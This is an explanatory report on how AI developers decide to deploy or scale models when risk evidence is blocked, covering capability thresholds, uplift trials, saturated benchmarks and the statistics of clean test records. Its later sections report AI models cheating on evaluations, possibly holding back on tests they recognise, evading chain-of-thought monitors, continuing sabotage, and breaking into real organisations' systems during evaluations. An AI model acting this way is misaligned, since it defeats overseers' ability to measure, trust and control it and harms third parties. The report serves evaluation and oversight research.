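# Deciding to deploy or scale AI systems when the evidence needed cannot be collected

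## What does it mean that the evidence cannot be collected?

A company that has built a new artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whether to let people use it and, soon, whether to train a stronger one. Both decisions depend on evidence about the harm a model could do. Some of that evidence is often unavailable when the decision is due, because collecting it would injure someone, break a law, take years or require data that only real use can produce. The company must still choose whether to go ahead, stop or wait.

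Anthropic, an American AI company, faced such a decision in May 2025, when its model Claude Opus 4 was ready for release. Under its policy, the company had to determine whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testing this directly would mean giving the model to such people and seeing whether they ended up with a weapon, which is not permissible. The testers instead used proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the real work. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of them than the previous model, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Neither result settled the question, and the company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger safeguards.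 It released the model with those safeguards, continued evaluating it, and kept open the possibility of removing the safeguards later.

### Deployment, scaling and thresholds

Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when only the developer's own staff and systems use the model, so a developer may already have deployed a model that it withholds from the public. Internal use can also carry risks. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to execute code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first.

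Scaling means training a more capable model by using more computing power, data or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The developer must decide whether to train the model before it exists, so they cannot test it first.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, here usually something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes several forms. In one, the model, equipped with software tools, attempts activities that an attack might require. In another, called a human uplift trial, people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing the task, compared with the tools they already have. Nobody can run such tests constantly, so developers add a safety buffer by choosing a pass mark meant to show that the model is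 still some months, or some amount of training computation, short of the danger level.

That danger level is the capability threshold, the point at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Its wording determines what evidence would count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds side by side. Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asked whether it gives novices "meaningful" assistance compared with the tools available in 2021, so a literal test would need a comparison group using 2021 tools. Neither threshold includes a number, so someone would have to judge how much help is too much even after a perfect experiment.

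Thresholds of this kind appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers describe their tests, safeguards and conditions for holding back a model. METR, a research organisation, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now contains both the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally and unconditionally.

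Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, known as a rule-out, is harder than showing that it has one. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading test results as lower bounds. Developers do still claim rule-outs. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that, before releasing the model, Anthropic concluded it could not replace the specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had not established whether the model had reached the lower threshold. Under the rule that then applied, described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold got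 the same safeguards as one that had reached it.

### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

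Both bodies write for governments, whose choice differs from a developer's. A government that waits for evidence before restricting AI systems usually lets releases continue, whereas a developer that waits for evidence before releasing a system holds it back. Much disagreement about caution comes from people who have different defaults in mind.

Bengio and colleagues describe a separate problem, the evaluation gap, in which pre-deployment tests fail to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They give three reasons. First, many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right multiple-choice answer. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Third, no set of tests covers every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests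 in the past tense.

Some evidence supports the second reason. When researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic, the models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. This finding concerns everyday errors and gives no estimate of how far tests might misjudge the risk of a weapon. But it shows that two models with nearly the same scores can behave quite differently, so a developer may complete many tests and still lack the evidence it needs.

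### Eight obstacles

Blocked evidence is evidence that is relevant to a decision but that nobody can get before the decision must be made. The obstacles differ, and some are more likely to be removed than others.

Some studies are feasible but off limits. A study may be unethical because it would wrong its participants, as it would if researchers assigned half a school class to smoke for thirty years. It may be unsafe, like driving a car onto a frozen lake to learn whether the ice will hold. Bengio and colleagues note that testing for some dangerous abilities could require prompting a model to carry out tasks involved in weapons development. The information may also be illegal to obtain or secret, as an applicant's medical file is to an employer. Anthropic withholds the details of the attack scenarios it worries about most to avoid encouraging attempts. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders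 can't check whether the tests fit the threat without those details.

Other studies would be too big or too slow to run. A driver who has had no accident this year has learned almost nothing about whether her tyres are the safer brand, because finding out would take thousands of drivers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise points out that when a harm is rare enough, a dangerous model is nearly as likely as a safe one to produce a clean result. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 independent requests, a test of 520 requests will find none about 95% of the time. Other studies take longer than the decision allows, just as a homeowner who must paint this spring cannot wait to see which paint lasts fifteen years. Anthropic reports that classifying a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so time is shortest when the answer matters most.

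Sometimes the evidence exists but the investigator lacks access to it. AI developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how internal tests came out, but Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this never reaches outsiders. Investigators who were given access could collect this evidence without a new experiment.

Evidence can also be impossible to collect because the available test is inadequate. If every model scores near the top of a benchmark, it can barely distinguish between them, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms gives the same reading for everyone above that weight. A less familiar problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. Running the same tests more times solves neither problem.

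The last obstacle is that some evidence appears only after a system is released and people use it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a medical setting in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Several of these obstacles can apply to the same question. Directly testing weapons uplift, for example, would be unethical, unsafe and slow, and would involve secret information. Removing any one of these obstacles would leave the others in place.

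### Missing, blocked and self-inflicted

Some missing evidence could have been collected. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that deploy the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, recorded each time a clinician overrode it, and watched for drift. Hospital B let clinicians use it as they liked and recorded only its accuracy. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy, but Hospital B could have collected the same evidence if it had planned to.

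Evidence that could once have been collected can become impossible to collect later. Once a system has run for a year without records, nobody can reconstruct what would have happened if it had not been deployed. It is therefore fair to ask whether a decision-maker could have obtained the evidence by starting to collect it when they first had reason to want it.

Srivastava and Sah also state the shortfall formally. Let Conf(*D* | *E*) be the confidence, between 0 and 1, that evidence *E* warrants decision *D*, and let τ(*D*) be the confidence that the decision requires, which is higher when a mistake would be worse. The evidence falls short when

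Conf(*D* | *E*) < τ(*D*).

They prescribe no single way of calculating the left side, so the formula will not decide any actual case. It matters in practice because they require the organisation to fix τ beforehand. Otherwise, a company short of evidence could relax τ until the evidence it has is enough.

Some doubts cannot be resolved with evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the open objections to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One objection is that continued use of AI agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The paper rates this objection as serious and states that neither more evidence nor better argument can resolve it. A developer that waited for it to be resolved would therefore never reach a decision.

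It also matters who created the obstacle. If a study needs four months and the launch is in two, the study is impossible only as long as the launch date stands. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. That pressure is real, but it differs from the danger of handling a pathogen because a company can choose to accept the loss, rivals can agree to wait, and a regulator can make all of them wait. A developer that cites lack of time should therefore also have to justify its deadline. Claude Opus 4 is a mixed case. Anthropic did not create the danger of the direct test, and it had begun preparing stronger safeguards before it knew that it needed them, but it chose to launch before its remaining evaluation was finished.

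### Waiting, and what lies between release and refusal

If a developer decides to wait, patients and researchers go without whatever good the model would have done them, and cybersecurity defenders may go without a tool they need. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recounts how Anthropic found that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in every major web browser and operating system, and gave several organisations access so that they could secure their systems. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, those organisations would have had to find the flaws by other means. While a developer waits, a rival may also release something similar, and the developer may go on using its own model internally.

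Whether waiting helps depends on why the evidence can't be collected. Four more months is enough time to finish a four-month study, but waiting doesn't help if the study is unethical, because it will be just as unethical next year. Delay does have the advantage that a developer can end it at any time, while some releases are permanent. The debate over the precautionary principle is about whether uncertainty should by itself shift the decision towards restriction.

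The choice is in any case wider than yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. From most open to most closed, a developer can:

- publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and modify, and that the developer cannot recall;
- offer the model to everyone through a controlled online service, under rules of use;
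- do the same with extra safeguards against the feared misuse, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4;
- start with a small group of users and widen access in stages;
- admit only vetted organisations, as with Mythos;
- keep the model for internal use;
- suspend all use while tests or work on safeguards continue;
- stop development, as METR quotes Meta promising to do if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

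Each option calls for different evidence. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely much on safeguards, because others can remove them, so its case rests largely on what the model cannot do. A developer that keeps the model behind monitoring can argue that the monitoring works. In the safety case from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the possibility that a model recognises its tests weighs heavily against the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, but does not apply to the claims that rest on control. Anthropic could therefore release Claude Opus 4 without settling what the model was capable of, provided the safeguards held. It could test the safeguards, and outside researchers working for rewards, together with other testers, found a small number of potentially effective ways around them. Anthropic says it identified fixes for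 these.

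## Which tests of advanced AI are blocked or uninformative?

Researchers cannot directly test how much a model helps people build weapons, but they can give beginners a harmless task that requires similar skills and measure how much the model helps with that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind.

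### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

In the summer of 2025, the team brought 153 people with very little lab experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Together, the tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

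The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models gave no help. The team had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

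After seeing these results, the team pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. The group with language models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the same people were counted at multiple steps, so these results are not independent.

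The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one procedure. Other features of the design may have made the models seem less capable than they are. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one, and the trial included no experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

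The models were also old by the time the results were published. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and other models of that generation, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the final session and 13 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

More money could fund a larger trial, and researchers could start testing a new model sooner if they had a permanent site with participants on call. The laboratory work would still take weeks, and the direct test would be dangerous even if a government made it legal.

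### Tests that models have outgrown

Laboratory trials are rare, so developers rely heavily on tests that a computer can run and mark. These tests are fast, but many have become too easy for current models. METR's time horizon is a well-documented example. METR gives a model software tasks and compares its results with how long skilled people take on the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

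To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Its collection has few tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, and METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly everything in the collection, METR cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and met a further problem. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

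| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so whether it looks ordinary or far ahead of all earlier models depends on the scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

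METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the level that OpenAI's policy calls Critical for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the model is ordinary, but the trend would support the same conclusion even if the model had jumped ahead of it, whereas a good test would detect such a jump.

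Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had also become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The employees know the work well, but the sample is small and they were judging their own employer's model.

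Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the biology risk evaluations that AI companies had published and found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also found that models quickly reach top scores on such benchmarks and that the implications for real risk are uncertain. The laboratory trial supports the second finding, since language models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work.

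Developers and testers can build harder tests with enough money and time, but long tasks are expensive. The surest way to find out how long a task takes a skilled person is to pay one to do it. If that takes a month, there may be a newer model to test by the time they finish.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Even a difficult test is uninformative if it measures something other than the danger. Anthropic published recommendations on this in a post that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. Anthropic wrote that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The score can change with details such as the order of the answer options or whether the questions are multiple-choice.

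Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the post's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs help. Single-message tests can also miss harmful responses that come later in a conversation. People often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

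Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and experts on the harm being tested design tests together. It also recommends that developers check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the set-up so that others can repeat the test. These steps take money and staff time but don't require a new law or a scientific breakthrough, so a developer that has skipped them can hardly claim that better evidence could not be collected.

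### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. In January 2026, Anthropic gave two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one on the 24th and one on the 26th, to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend). According to a summary that Anthropic published and Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time. According to the summary, the testing should not be counted as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether its behaviour fits what its developers intend).

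Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organisation's assessments, records only that Apollo declined to provide an assessment of the model. A less careful tester could have reported Apollo's observations as evidence that the model had no problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. It looked for attempts to sabotage research on AI safety and found none. The model mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier models tested for comparison. But when testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models and 50% for guessing. Of the three models, it was therefore the best at identifying evaluations but the least likely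 to mention them unprompted, so such remarks are a poor measure of awareness. Apollo heard many such remarks and the institute heard few, so the rate probably also depends on the scenario.

To test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with users' misuse. In three scenarios that were more contrived, including one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, misbehaviour stayed close to zero. Scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was concealing knowledge. For this model, awareness of being tested seems to have affected some tests of conduct more than tests of ability. This conclusion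 is provisional because, in the blackmail scenario, the suppression reduced but did not eliminate the model's unstated recognition of the test.

Results also depend on how the tester sets up the scenario. UK AISI later ran "continuation" tests, which check whether a model will carry on with sabotage already under way. None of the models in that round sabotaged research unprompted. In the continuation tests, however, Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time and Mythos Preview 7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

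Newer models still show signs of knowing when they are being tested. Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast, a trade news site. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that OpenAI's own biology tests showed slight declines in places, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. The published results do not rule out this guess, but the tests may simply have measured different skills.

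Apollo has continued to assess models, often by comparing them with other models. In July 2026, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. Such a comparison is informative only if the new model is no better at hiding its behaviour than the old ones.

With more time, Apollo could have designed its new experiments, and money can make test scenarios more realistic. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects only limited success from added realism, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company says its measures of whether models know they are being tested are imperfect, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A law could require a developer to wait for better tests, but nobody yet knows how to build a test that a capable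 model cannot recognise.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers and automated monitors read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or has noticed it is being tested. Reading it is useful only as long as the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes its tests of the model, that monitoring was less effective than for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and it found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions. But thezvi quotes a later OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even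 better at evading the monitors in some tests.

Monitors can also watch what a model does. Forkast reports that monitoring actions alone worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitoring may be enough to stop an agent during an attack, but it gives less insight into why a model behaved well in a test.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when evaluators can no longer read a model's reasoning. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that, in 25 scenarios from the testing company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring only 0.8% of the time. This may well be progress after GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR had warned that much less open misbehaviour in future models could mean that they had learnt to evade detection. It had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI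 could catch misconduct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an alignment assessment should lower concern only if it would reliably have found misalignment.

Developers can partly protect this evidence by not training a model against its written reasoning. If they penalise suspicious thoughts, the model may learn not to write them down. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. A law could require every developer to avoid it, though OpenAI's experience suggests that this may not be enough.

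### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, some tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Kumari, OpenAI said the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and had tried to get information about it.

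At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company's explanation has been disputed. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that the company told Congress in a letter to see the incidents as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A properly sealed test environment would solve the problem if misconfiguration was the whole cause, but if the models' own tendencies contributed, testers also have to plan for a model that looks for a way out.

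Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Ryan reports that in its November post, Anthropic said it had also temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. It had hardened its test environments, and it now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection.

The suspensions protect third parties, but they limit the evidence available about the models that most need testing. To find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, testers often switch off its normal safeguards and give it tools, which also makes an escape more harmful. Disconnecting the model from the internet reduces that danger, but it makes the test less like real use and perhaps easier for the model to detect.

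Developers can remove much of this obstacle with money and engineering time, and Anthropic describes its halt to internet-access tests as temporary. Legal limits are harder to remove. A developer can build a replica of a company's network and let a model attack it, but it needs the owner's consent to let the model attack the real network.

### What outsiders do not see

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, another version without the usual guardrails, and the unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company. This is considerable access by industry standards, since developers do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard.

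METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check for trade secrets, and says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

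Even with this level of access, METR could not answer some questions, such as whether continued training was making models better behaved or only better at evading the monitors. It says no ordinary pre-release evaluation can answer this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Government testers can also have limited access and time. UK AISI could choose what to test in Claude Opus 4.6, but it had only three working days with an early version. It later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. It also cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident of escaping detection. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it suspected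 that there might be undetected misbehaviour.

Law could do more here than anywhere else, because the evidence already exists and a legislature could require developers to show it to an inspector without publishing it. Money would help only with staffing. Developers can also give outsiders access voluntarily. In November 2026, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported on a four-month pilot, not yet under way, in which six specialists from Apollo will look for signs of hidden sabotage by models inside OpenAI. They will see some of the source code and training data, test results and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. It may not remove a conclusion from Apollo's two public reports for being unfavourable, but it may have evidence removed,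 so readers may not see everything that supports Apollo's conclusions.

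## How much does a clean test record prove?

Suppose a developer runs a test many times and the model never does anything dangerous. The test is still hard for current models, no model recognises it as a test, and outsiders can see the results. How reassuring this record is depends on how many times the developer ran the test, how rare the dangerous behaviour is, and how likely the test was to reveal it.

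### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the chance of another. The chance that *n* trials all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

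(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons with more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 operations without a death would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

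The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. The numbers of trials below come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last column shows each rate multiplied by ten million uses a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |

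A developer could therefore run about 300,000 trials without a failure and still be unable to rule out 100 failures a day. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a usable recipe for a weapon.

A clean test record is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the two rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same run raises those odds by less than 3%.

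The upper limit is also easy to misuse. If two models have never failed, but one was tested 300 times and the other 3,000, the first has a limit ten times as high, so comparing their limits mostly shows which was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits, for example by multiplying them along a chain of events, compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that limits chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate.

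### Rates too low to test

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer.

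In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a slightly stricter case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the expected wait would still be 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

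Engineers also can't avoid impractically long tests by extrapolating from how a program improves as they find and fix its faults. The easy faults show up first, and each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one experiment, removing six faults reduced the share of inputs on which a program failed from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Aviation authorities therefore accept other kinds of evidence for such software.

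A developer can test a language model faster than a flight computer by running thousands of copies at once and getting an answer from each within seconds. But a person or another model must also judge whether each answer is dangerous, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output can take much longer than producing it. Running copies in parallel also helps little if a failure takes weeks to develop, as it might when an agent works on a long project.

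Self-driving cars present the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

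Even that test would fail most cars that should pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock found that testing some claims could require hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

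Injuries are much more common than deaths. There were 78 per 100 million miles in 2015, according to RAND testimony, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough to bound a car's injury rate at that level. Developers of AI models can likewise count minor failures, but this is useful only if minor failures predict catastrophic ones, and a car that rarely has minor collisions may still misread an unusual junction at full speed.

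### What a long clean record adds

The rule of three gives a limit, but a developer may want to know how long a good record is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini answer this for an observer who knows nothing in advance about the system's reliability. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

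After 30 days without a serious incident, a system has an even chance of another 30 days without one, but only about an 8% chance of another year. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of another billion.

Engineers don't start from complete ignorance, since they know how they built the system. The formula can include this knowledge, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on it. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The observer can reach that conclusion only by having essentially believed it before the test. The belief may be justified, but the justification has to come from something other than the test.

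A developer might point instead to its history of safe products. If its first *n* products all met their safety requirement, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the ninth product still has a one-in-ten chance of failing to meet its requirement. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is particularly weak for an AI model built to do things its predecessors couldn't.

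### Power and Bayes' rule

So far, we have considered failures that enough testing would reveal. But a test can also miss a danger that is present throughout, for instance because the testers never ask the right question. A test's power is the probability that it detects a danger that is present.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change one's mind. It needs the power, the probability of danger before the test, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test flags a safe model:

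P(danger | clean) = P(danger) × (1 − power) / [P(danger) × (1 − power) + P(safe) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, 760 of the 800 safe models pass. A test with a power of 0.7 catches 140 of the dangerous models and misses 60. Then 60 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous, so a clean result reduces the probability of danger from 20% to 7.3%. With a power of 0.3, the test misses 140 dangerous models, and a clean result reduces the probability only to 15.6%.

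The harmless-virus trial had a roughly 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it is closer to the second case than to the first.

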